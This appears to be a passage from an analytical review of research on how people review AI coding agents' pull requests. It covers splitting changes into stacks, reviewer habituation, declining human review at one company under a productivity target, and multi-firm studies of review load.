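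Screen recordings showed that participants with two pull requests opened more of the surrounding code, following calls from one file to another before they judged an edit. Those with the mixed pull request explored less and more often went straight from the purpose of an edit to a verdict on it. Di Biase and colleagues think this difference explains the false alarms. In one, a reviewer complained that only one class used a method, when other classes used it too.

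Reviewers also preferred the split version, and some who had received the mixed one asked for two separate changes. Fewer false alarms mean less work for the author, who has to answer each one. But for 100-line changes, the experiment gives no reason to expect that splitting will catch more bugs.

### How agents package their work

Agents often combine several tasks in one change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of the agent-authored pull requests it examined did this, and that "too large" was among the three most common reasons for rejection. It attributes the problem partly to people's broad instructions and advises developers to split such changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which projects merged larger agent changes less often. The size may put reviewers off, or large changes may involve harder tasks and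 fail more often.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests on GitHub and finds fairly small differences in the number of lines added or changed. Agents and humans differ more clearly in how they divide the work into commits and how widely they spread edits across files.

Agents can split their output, but in the available accounts a person usually asks them to. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines how several experienced developers describe working with agents. Two of them, Ronacher and Hashimoto, explicitly make reviewable pieces part of the task. "I generally create PR-sized chunks that I can review," one developer wrote. Before handing over a task, another developer, Steinberger, considers its "blast radius", meaning how much of the program it will disturb. These are the habits of a few enthusiasts, and none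 of this work measured whether reviewers catch more defects when an agent has divided its own change.

### Stacked pull requests

Unrelated tasks can go into separate pull requests that reviewers handle in any order. The later parts of a single large feature need the earlier ones, so developers split it into stacked pull requests, a series of small changes that each build on the one before.

Every pull request on GitHub has a base, the branch that GitHub compares it with and merges it into. The base is normally the main branch. In a stack, only the bottom pull request has the main branch as its base, and each of the others is based on the branch below it. The third pull request's diff therefore shows only its own changes, although its branch also contains the first two. The author can continue with later parts while a colleague reviews the first, and the team merges the stack from the bottom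 up.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let customers of a booking site move a booking to another date, and the agent returns 1,200 changed lines. She tells it to divide them into four parts:

1. 350 lines move the existing date checks into a shared file, without changing what they do.
2. 200 lines extend the database so that it keeps a booking's earlier dates.
3. 400 lines contain the rules for moving a booking, such as who pays if the new date costs more, and their tests.
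4. 250 lines add the button, the form and the confirmation email.

Each part now needs a different kind of review. For the first, someone has to check that the moved code is identical, and for the third, the reviewer has to know the pricing rules. She can reject the third part and still merge the two below it, whereas with a single pull request she would have to accept or reject everything. Four files are now at the top of a list instead of one, which should help if the effect that Fregnan and colleagues found carries over.

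Stacks are tedious to maintain. If the reviewer asks for a correction in part 1, the author has to carry it through the other three branches, and on teams where new code cancels an approval, colleagues may have to approve those parts again. People often avoid stacks for this reason. An agent can update the branches, which saves the author some work but doesn't reduce the reviewers' work.

### The case against splitting

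Splitting the 1,200-line change doesn't reduce the lines to review. At 400 lines an hour, the four parts take about 53, 30, 60 and 38 minutes, which add up to the same three hours. In the experiments, neither di Biase's participants nor Tao and Kim's students were significantly faster with split changes. A team that adopts stacks is therefore unlikely to spend less time on review.

The best argument for splitting a change into a stack of smaller pull requests is that reviewers would spend more time on it. Few people will spend three uninterrupted hours on one pull request, but they might well spend an hour on each of several. If reviewers read small changes more slowly, as Baum's participants did, dividing the change should lead them to read more of it properly.

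Baum and colleagues compared different changes of different sizes, rather than splitting one large change. Di Biase and colleagues did split a change, but it had only 100 lines, which a reviewer can manage in one sitting. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for agents, a change of a thousand lines or more reviewed whole or as a stack. It is reasonable to expect splitting to help there, but how much is unknown.

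A more serious objection is that the combined change can be wrong even if each part is correct on its own. Suppose part 2 of the booking change stores dates in the hotel's time zone, and the form in part 4 sends them in the customer's. A customer in Sydney who moves a booking in Lisbon then gets the wrong night, but a reviewer who sees only one of the two parts finds nothing wrong. This is a delocalized defect, and the stack splits it across two diffs that different people may read days apart.

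The experiments don't show how often this happens. Di Biase's two pull requests contained unrelated work, so each planted defect naturally fell on one side of the split. In Baum's small change, 76% of reviewers caught the swapped arguments, but the method and the call were on the same page. Fewer would probably have caught the error if the two had been in separate pull requests. Tao and Kim planned to test changes that a tool had divided too finely, but had not yet done so when they published. *Does Order Matter?* found that the smallest pull requests were not the safest, which also suggests that splitting a change too finely can make review worse.

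Stacking also hides the purpose of the change. A reviewer who approves the new database table in part 2 has accepted a decision about how the feature will work before seeing the feature. By part 4, with three parts merged, it is awkward to suggest that the site should have offered cancellation and rebooking instead.

Two precautions deal with much of this. The author can split the change where few assumptions cross from one part to another, and keep the code that writes a date in the same part as the code that reads it, even if that part grows to 500 lines. Someone can also read the combined diff before the first merge to check whether the feature is the right one and whether the parts agree. That reading need not cover every line, but it adds to the three hours. An agent that has split its own work is poorly placed to do this check, because a misunderstanding about the dates would have shaped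 both the code and where it split the change.

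## Repeat reviewers of agent pull requests on GitHub

Participants in the experiments on file order and splitting reviewed a dozen changes at most. A person whose team relies on a coding agent may review hundreds, and may read the fiftieth less closely than the first. Habituation is a weakening response to something met repeatedly, and in code review it means that close reading gives way to routine approval. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can occur even on a reviewer's first pull request.

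*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation in GitHub's records. The researchers used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents submitted to projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The reviews they studied span about seven months of 2025. The dataset contains 16,895 reviews by 2,494 people, most of whom reviewed only a few agent pull requests. They kept the 400 people who had reviewed ten or more, who together wrote 11,429 reviews, about two thirds of the total.

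### Comparing reviewers with their earlier selves

Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer's approval rate with the same person's earlier rate. A rise in the average across GitHub could instead come from new reviewers who are more lenient. They sorted each reviewer's reviews by date, split them at the midpoint, and calculated the approval rate in each half. For example, a reviewer who approved three of their first ten pull requests and five of their last ten would show a rise of 20 percentage points.

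They also divided each reviewer's history into ten steps, called experience deciles, and pooled the reviews at each step. For a person with 50 reviews, the first decile is their first five reviews and the last is their latest five.

| Measure | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
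| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first decile to the last, and the number of inline comments (those on specific lines) fell by 22%. The approval rate rose less between the two halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages its earlier and later deciles. The paper reports change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but its decile figures imply rates of about 9% and 7%.

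Just over half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. Only five of the 400 approved every time. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) describe the overall shift as small in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same 400 people. The average change was about a quarter of the typical spread in individual changes.

The approval rate is easy to misread because it is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. One pull request can collect several reviews, since even a plain comment can count as one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted an average of 3.6 human reviews per Copilot pull request in AIDev. If each pull request receives one approval among those 3.6 reviews, the approval rate is 28%. If the same pull requests needed only 2.6 reviews each, the rate would be 38%. The rate can therefore rise by ten points because of fewer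 rounds of correction, without reviewers approving any more pull requests.

### What comments and waiting times measure

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over learned trust as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote as many as before. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned that they could trust the agents, they would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

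However, reviewers comment when they have something to raise, so fewer comments do not show that they read less. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes on an agent's change in February and comments on two faults. In June she spends 20 minutes on another change, finds no faults and approves it without comment. Approvals also tend to carry fewer comments than requests for changes, so almost anything that raises the approval rate will lower the comment count.

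The comments that people did write hardly changed. Yu, Liu and Zhang found an average length of 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last, and no steady decline in vocabulary, technical detail or concrete suggestions. They had expected comments to become vaguer before approvals rose, which would have given teams an early warning. In a comparison based on a language model, people's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance, but each person's changed in a different direction. A program built on those differences was barely better at recognizing late comments than one that always guessed "late" (0.74 against 0.71, where 1 is a perfect score). Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, so they had little room to get worse.

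The median time from the opening of a pull request to a review rose 3.5-fold, from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early halves to 13.5 in their late halves. One might expect reflexive approval to shorten this time. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers let agent pull requests wait longer and then spent less time on them. The longer wait was measured, but the shorter reading time is a guess. The measure starts when the pull request opens, so a review of a corrected version two days later counts as a 48-hour wait even if the reviewer responded to the correction at once.

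The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat over the period, so shorter changes do not explain the rise in approvals. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either. The comparison uses 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, and 728 people had reviewed both kinds. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agent rate was ten points higher than that. The gap was wider still in July, but that month has only 207 reviews of human-written changes.

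The January figures are mild evidence against automation bias among people new to agents, because they were more suspicious of agents' work than of their colleagues' work. The figures are also consistent with people having changed their minds for good reasons.

### Better agents

The companies behind the four agents with the most repeat reviewers all released updates during 2025. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would probably have approved more of it and commented less. The comparison with human-written changes cannot rule out this effect, because the updates did not apply to human authors.

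Yu and colleagues offer two arguments against this explanation. They fitted a regression for each reviewer, predicting approval from experience (the number of agent reviews done so far) and the date. Experience predicted approval, and the date added almost nothing. But experience and date rise together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate their effects.

The other argument is that among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This makes it less likely that a single agent's improvement explains the trend, but all three could have improved. Across all repeat reviewers, only Copilot's rise of 9.1 points is clearly more than chance. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time, and that rising approval would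 be rational if the agents had improved.

Merge rates changed less. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and estimated the chance that the project merged an agent's pull request in each part. The estimates were 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study covers only Python projects, includes merges that nobody reviewed, and follows projects instead of people, so it does not contradict the rise in approvals. But it gives little evidence that agent code was getting into projects much more easily.

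Early in the instructor project's use of Devin, a maintainer requested several revisions to one of the agent's pull requests and wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". In the last quarter, the same maintainer approved another Devin pull request with minimal discussion, after it had passed 13 of its 15 automated checks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues present this example as people and agents adapting to each other, but the maintainer could equally have stopped looking closely. The record doesn't show what the other two checks were or whether anyone considered them.

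### Safer tasks

Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. After a few failures, a team might stop asking it to redesign the login system and have it update the documentation instead. Approvals would then rise and comments would fall even if the agent had not improved and reviewers were just as attentive.

The work could have become easier even though the size of pull requests stayed flat, which Yu and colleagues treat as evidence that it did not. A 60-line change to documentation is much easier to approve than a 60-line change to payment code. Kraishan had the same difficulty when comparing agents with people. The agents' code held up reasonably well, but he could not tell whether agents write cautious code or people give them small, well-defined jobs.

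If teams gave agents the safer, routine work, that might also explain why approvals of human-written changes fell. People would be left with the harder changes, and reviewers would send more of those back. This is speculation, but reviewers getting used to agents would not explain why they became stricter with their colleagues.

### Reviewers who launched the agent

Some of the 400 reviewers had probably given the agent the task themselves. They would know what they had asked for and may have rejected earlier attempts before the pull request was opened, so they could have good reasons to approve it quickly and without comment. AIDev's review records include the reviewer, agent, outcome and time, but the study did not establish who had requested the work.

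*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the user who submitted them, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 agent pull requests from the first commit to the merge or closure. For Codex and Claude Code, a person's account made the first commit in more than 95% of cases. For Copilot, Cursor and Devin, the agent made it in at least 96%, though a person may still have assigned the task. Human accounts made almost all the merges that the researchers could classify.

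Agent pull requests that reviewers launched themselves could explain a rise in approvals only if their share grew as reviewers gained experience. That seems plausible for someone who starts by reviewing colleagues' agent pull requests and later begins using the agent too. There is no published figure for how often this happened.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could compare new reviewers with experienced ones in the same month. Someone who first reviewed an agent's work in June 2025 saw the same improved agents as someone who had been reviewing since January, but had not had time to become habituated. For a more direct test, researchers could insert known defects into agent pull requests, with the team's consent, and track the share that each reviewer catches over several months.

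| Explanation | New and experienced reviewers in the same month | Share of planted defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Experienced reviewers approve more often | Falls with experience |
| Better agents | Both approve at the same rising rate | Stays about the same |
| Safer tasks | Any gap closes when both review the same kind of task | Stays about the same |
| Reviewers who launched the agent | Any gap closes when the comparison leaves those reviewers out | Stays about the same |

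Comparing repeat reviewers with newcomers would not settle the question alone, because experienced reviewers may approve more often after learning to recognize sound work. Planted defects would distinguish this from less careful reading, although a reviewer who has rightly concluded that the agent makes few mistakes may also read less and catch a smaller share. Suppose 100 agent pull requests used to contain ten defects and reviewers caught half, so five got through. If the agent now makes four defects per 100 and reviewers catch a quarter, three get through. Fewer defects reach the main code, but the reviewers would be less likely to notice if the agent got worse.

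The number of defects that reach the main code therefore also matters. Yu, Liu and Zhang call defects found after the merge the cleanest test, but AIDev does not include them. Kraishan added a rough measure by searching for reverts in the 90 days after each merge. The overall revert rate was 11.5% for human-written changes, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. This is somewhat reassuring for Copilot, whose reviewers became more approving, but the figures do not show whether its revert rate rose as reviewers gained experience.

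Kraishan searched the commits to the file that each pull request changed most for messages that mention a revert. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it may count the reversal of a different change to the same file. Still, both studies draw on AIDev, so a researcher could group the reverts by the approving reviewer's experience.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, taking a second look at long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval trends next to data on defects. Rotation makes sense if the problem is habituation. If reviewers have instead learned where a particular agent goes wrong, rotation replaces them with people who haven't. The second look is the better first step because it is useful whichever explanation is right, and it provides the missing evidence on whether a second reader finds faults in the approved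 changes.

### Pull requests with no human review on record

The 400 reviewers all kept submitting reviews, so the dataset may miss the most habituated developers, those who became so used to an agent that they merged its work without reviewing it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev had no recorded review. Among the reviewed ones, AI reviewers alone had commented on 59%, people alone on 10%, and both on 31%. Of all the pull requests, 16% showed any sign of human participation.

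Duma et al. could not distinguish silent approvals from pull requests that nobody reviewed, so some of the other 84% may have been reviewed. He et al. could count silent approvals inside a company.

The comparison with human-written changes is more informative, because missing records affect both sides. In projects that had both kinds, 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones showed some human participation, but the comments differed. Agent pull requests averaged 0.43 comments that were neither commands to an agent nor messages about automated checks, compared with 0.74 for human-written ones, although this category also includes remarks such as "thanks". About a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were commands to an agent.

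Steering an agent with commands may involve judgment. "Fix the failing test" might come from someone who has studied the failure or from someone who has seen only that the check failed. Agents' code may also receive more attention than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or more mistakes to correct.

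### Eye movements in a single session

GitHub's records cannot show whether a reviewer read the code, but eye tracking gives better evidence. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used it with 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations, who each reviewed four short Python files presented as pull requests. In two of the files, a label said that an AI tool had generated one or two passages and gave the prompt, though people had written all the code. Some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one, so any difference came from what reviewers believed about the code, not from the code itself.

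The label made people look longer. On one 25-line passage, participants' eyes rested on the code for about 15 seconds longer, a 60% increase. The increase was about five seconds, or a third, on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and negligible on very short or simple passages. This is some evidence against automation bias, at least in a first encounter.

The length of the eye's jumps between resting points did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time but were no more thorough. That conclusion relies heavily on one measure. Reviewers who follow the same path through the code but stop longer at each point may well be thinking harder about it. The unlabelled version also had no prompt, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants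 said they used.

The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment cannot show whether looking longer helped them find more. The interviews suggest that the label affected what some people looked for. Participants who trusted AI tended to check style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Twenty of the 32 said their approach had not changed at all, but many of them still gave the labelled passages some extra attention.

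These results are compatible with the rise in approvals on GitHub. The session lasted an hour, and the tool named in the label was fictional, so participants had no record of its successes to make them less careful. They had no queue of other pull requests and no colleagues waiting for a merge, and they knew that a device was tracking their eyes. In these conditions an "AI-generated" label is new to reviewers, and they look more closely. Similarly, reviewers in January 2025 approved agents' work less readily than their colleagues' work. After seeing two hundred such labels, mostly on changes that turned out fine, the same person may hardly notice them. To find out, researchers would have to bring the same reviewers back after several months of daily agent pull requests and, this time, count the planted faults they catch.

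## A company that set out to double its merged pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He et al. studied what followed. They do not name the company, which sells an online customer support platform to other businesses. It gave them its private GitHub records and the usage logs of its AI tools, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. With these records they could count silent approvals, which was not possible with the public AIDev data.

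Conditions at the company were unusually favorable for AI tools. It paid for commercial tools without limiting their use, and it was quickly adding new repositories, where the tools raised output far more than in old ones. For these reasons, He and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry. The company took no part in the analysis, but its data are private, so other researchers cannot check the results.

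### How the company reached its target

By April 2026, the tenth month, merged pull requests per engineer had risen to 2.3 times their level in early 2025. The email itself had little effect. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using an AI tool with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to about one and a half times its earlier level. The rest of the increase was company-wide, and this method cannot attribute it to AI. Developers also chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause.

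The company's pull requests got larger, although the target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones, which would have raised the count and might have made review easier. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The average developer submitted 5,246 changed lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026.

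At 400 lines an hour, a developer who reviewed as much code as she wrote would have needed about 31 hours a month for it, or almost four working days, up from about 13 hours. Some of that code was probably in generated files that need little reading, but too little is known about them to estimate how much time they would save. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, about as fast as the number of active authors, while the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

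### Telling people from bots

Bots submitted about 38% of the reviews and wrote about half of the comments, so counting them as people would have hidden any decline in human review. To identify bots, He and colleagues checked account names and email addresses against known bots and typical bot patterns, such as names ending in "-bot". They looked for automated behavior in busy accounts that matched neither, such as repeated wording or many reviews with no text, and judged borderline cases by hand. They also counted a review as automated if its text followed a tool's template, whichever account had submitted it.

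This method is least reliable for silent approvals, because they contain no text to examine. It can overcount human review when a program approves changes through a developer's login, and undercount it when a developer who approves hundreds of changes without comment is mistaken for a program.

### Silent approvals in numbers

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the mandate.

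| Share of all pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review of any kind | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (with a human-written comment) | 39% | 21% |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% |
| No human review | 11% | 32% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The figures for silent approval and for no human review are calculated by subtraction. He and colleagues describe silent approvals as steady at about half of all pull requests. But human review as a whole shrank, so the share of human-reviewed pull requests with only a silent approval rose from 56% (50 of 89) to 69% (47 of 68).

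For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table apply to those two dates, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, even though their share of the total fell. The number with only a silent approval rose from 50 to about 146, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more pull requests than before, although each reviewer commented on about as many. In the company's records, the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Almost all of the extra work received a silent approval or no human review.

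A reviewer who approves a change silently may still have read it carefully. Half of the company's pull requests already got silent approvals before the surge, when the median change was 35 lines long, and a reviewer can read 35 lines properly and have nothing to add. The AI reviewer may also have caught faults that a person would have raised, and the author may have fixed them before anyone else looked. That would make silent approvals more common without reviewers being less careful. But larger changes normally attract more comments, and these changes were getting larger.

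A doubled workload could also produce the pattern of more approvals and fewer comments per review that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub and attributed to habituation. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests and the same number of hours has less time for each one, even without becoming habituated. The two causes can't be separated in the company's data, because the workload and the reviewers' experience with AI-written code grew together.

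The 32% of pull requests that no person reviewed depart further from the usual idea of a merge gate. At least half of them had an AI review, since only 16% of all pull requests lacked one. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which He and colleagues describe as routing work around human review.

### Slower review and faster merging

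The company's review queue slowed during 2025 and then appeared to recover. He and colleagues tracked the time from first commit to merge and found that the threshold for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

Merge times for pull requests with a substantive human review did not recover in the same way. Their threshold was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times fell because a smaller share of merged pull requests received a substantive review, down from a peak of 48% to 21%. A manager who saw only a chart of time to merge could have wrongly concluded that the review problem was solved.

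The researchers also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-created with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. They received about 9% more human comments, but went through the same number of review rounds and were just as likely to get a human review.

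He and colleagues see the extra comments as a sign that reviewers were more engaged, and the result counts against the idea that people approved AI-written code with little scrutiny while examining their colleagues' code properly. The 20% increase in time is weaker evidence of care, because it includes the time a pull request spends waiting.

A comparison within one month also cannot detect a decline that affects every pull request in that month. If reviewers in March 2026 skimmed everything, labelled and unlabelled changes would have received equally little attention. So the equal treatment of AI-written code is compatible with the fall in human review from 89% to 68%.

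Across the company, the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests also rose after the mandate, by roughly 40% on a scale that adds one to each count, even though a smaller share of pull requests had a substantive review. Reviewers may have chosen to concentrate their comments on fewer changes. Some comments may also have been commands to an agent, like many of those that Duma and colleagues counted.

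### The evidence that quality held up

He and colleagues found no sign that thinner review had let a lot more bad code through, which should have forced the company to undo more of it. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI.

Although the share of reverts fell, their number rose. By April 2026, monthly reverts per developer had grown about 1.4-fold, while total pull requests per developer had grown 1.8-fold. A developer who used to open 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would now open 180, about three of them reverts. The share is the better measure of how often a change fails, but the people on call have to deal with the number, which rose by about 40%.

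In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were almost seven percentage points less likely to be reverts than unlabelled ones. People usually create a revert with a button, so there is little reason for it to carry an AI label. The comparison does not show whether developers undid AI-written changes less often, because it does not trace each revert back to the change it undid.

Developers may also have had less reason to use reverts. Undoing a faulty change can break later changes that build on it, and an agent can often write a correction in minutes. A team in that position would fix faults with new changes, so its revert rate would stay low even if many faults got through. The company's figures fit this explanation well. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other type. He and colleagues cite this growth as evidence that developers were doing real work and not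 just chasing the target, but they acknowledge they cannot tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

To test for the second possibility, they checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests. But those authors also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. The check is sensible but coarse. About 45% of pull requests were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author anyway, and most of those fixes were presumably unrelated to the earlier change. The check also misses faults that a colleague repaired or that took a month to appear.

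The merge rate is the least informative of these measures. Labelled and unlabelled pull requests merged at about the same rate, and He and colleagues call the company's overall rate essentially flat. They also report that it drifted from 91% to 85%, a small change in the merged share, but one that raised the unmerged share from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have refused more changes, or developers may have abandoned more of an agent's attempts, which is easy to do when another attempt takes minutes. Because the company also changed its merge gate, a steady merge rate cannot show that the gate still works.

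The combined evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. It is a much weaker guide to outages, undiscovered security holes, or code that will be hard to change in two years. If developers stop understanding parts of the program because nobody has read them, the harm may not lead to any reverts.

### Why the AI label is not random

Every comparison between AI-written and other pull requests in the study depends on a label that the company attached. He and colleagues did not control the labeling and could not observe it. As on GitHub, developers may have given the agent their safer tasks. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month does not rule this out, because a developer could give the agent a simple report and make a billing change herself in the same week.

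The label is also inconsistent with the tools' usage logs. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had submitted at least one AI-labelled pull request. Another 87 developers had submitted one before their first logged use. Some developers were evidently using tools that the logs did not cover.

By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had the label. The remaining 10% are unlikely to be a fair sample of how people write code without AI, and they would include many of the reverts. The comparison is therefore weakest in the months when review had declined the most.

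The results on developer output are more reliable because they use the dates in the tool logs. The declines in human and substantive review are also more reliable because they are measured across all pull requests, with or without the label.

### Chen and Stratton's 655 firms

A single company might have made its reviews less thorough because of its own target or its own managers. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* covers hundreds of companies, and at first sight it seems to show the opposite. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and include activity on GitHub and in Jira, a program many firms use to track tasks. Chen and Stratton compare each firm before and after it adopted AI tools, using differences in when firms adopted them.

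The paper has changed as the data have grown, and reports of it give different numbers. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) describes an October version with more than 700 firms and data up to March 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes the 14 November draft, which covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

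| After firms adopted coding agents | October version | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49%, from submission to merge | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished work recorded in Jira | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The widely reported 49% is thus from the older version, and it measures something slightly different from the figure in the newer one. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the underlying averages, 7.03 days before and 10.48 days after. Both include the time a pull request spent waiting. Woodruff reports that, in the November draft, the active part of the review also took 58.5% longer, which is better evidence that people were doing more work.

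UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. This is the most persuasive sign of closer review, because a reviewer who asks for a change has usually read enough to object to something, whereas a longer wait or an extra comment can have many other causes.

Firms also moved people into review. In the October version, the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. In the November draft, Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor rose by 43.4% and coding labor fell by 22.7%. At He and colleagues' company, the reviewer pool grew about as fast as the number of authors, so there is no sign of a similar shift.

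Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of new code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew the claim after reading the November draft and now calls review "a working safeguard under heavy load". He points out that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, although Chen and Stratton's model implies that the incoming code was of lower quality. He takes this to mean that reviewers caught the extra bugs.

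He has two reasonable reservations. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may be better run than most, and bug reports in Jira don't measure outages. The paper has no data on incidents, although one of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve such code. Like reverts, bug reports depend on somebody noticing the fault and recording it.

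### Longer review, thinner review, or both

Woodruff's conclusion that the typical firm responds by "reading harder" is too strong, because the averages he relies on can rise while many changes get no attention. Suppose reviewers leave five comments on each of four pull requests and none on another six, an average of two. If output then doubles, and they leave 11 comments on each of five pull requests and none on the other 15, the average rises 38% to 2.75, but the share without any comment also rises, from 60% to 75%.

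Something like this happened at He and colleagues' company, where the average number of comments rose while the share of pull requests with any comments fell. The same may have happened at the 655 firms. Finding out would require dividing Chen and Stratton's data as He and colleagues divided theirs, into substantive reviews, silent approvals and pull requests that no person reviewed. Woodruff's account doesn't include that breakdown.

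But the two studies differ in how much of the review AI did, which probably matters a great deal. By March 2026, 80% of Chen and Stratton's firms used some form of AI review, yet AI agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae. At the company with the mandate, bots wrote about half of the comments, and AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. Most of the 655 firms still depended on people to examine the code, so the extra volume lengthened reviewers' queues. The company with the mandate had another way to get changes through, and its queue grew only for changes that still went to a careful human reviewer.

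It would therefore be wrong to treat this one company as typical of 2026. Other firms may do the same once they trust AI reviewers enough, since many already have the tools. But this company had a public target that rewarded merging, and firms without one may use AI review to support their reviewers rather than bypass them.

Other data mostly suggest that higher volume lengthens review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. Those teams may have differed from the others in many ways besides AI use. An analysis presented at a 2025 AI Engineer event found more pull requests and shorter merge times, but it mainly concerned interactive tools. Autonomous agents accounted for less than 0.2% of pull requests at the time. Developers who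 watch the code being written may catch some of the problems that would otherwise reach the reviewer, which could explain the difference.

Adding reviewers is difficult because a developer moved from writing to reviewing is useful only for the parts of the program she understands, and she understands them largely because she has worked on them. In the November draft, Woodruff reports that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar conclusion from different data. They estimate that AI and human effort are strong complements in producing software, so AI work is a poor replacement for scarce human work, and more of it achieves little without more human work.

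Pressure to bypass human review will probably grow. In the November draft, Chen and Stratton simulate the years up to 2031. Software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding does. Such a long-range simulation depends heavily on its assumptions, but an executive could want faster review without believing the exact figures.

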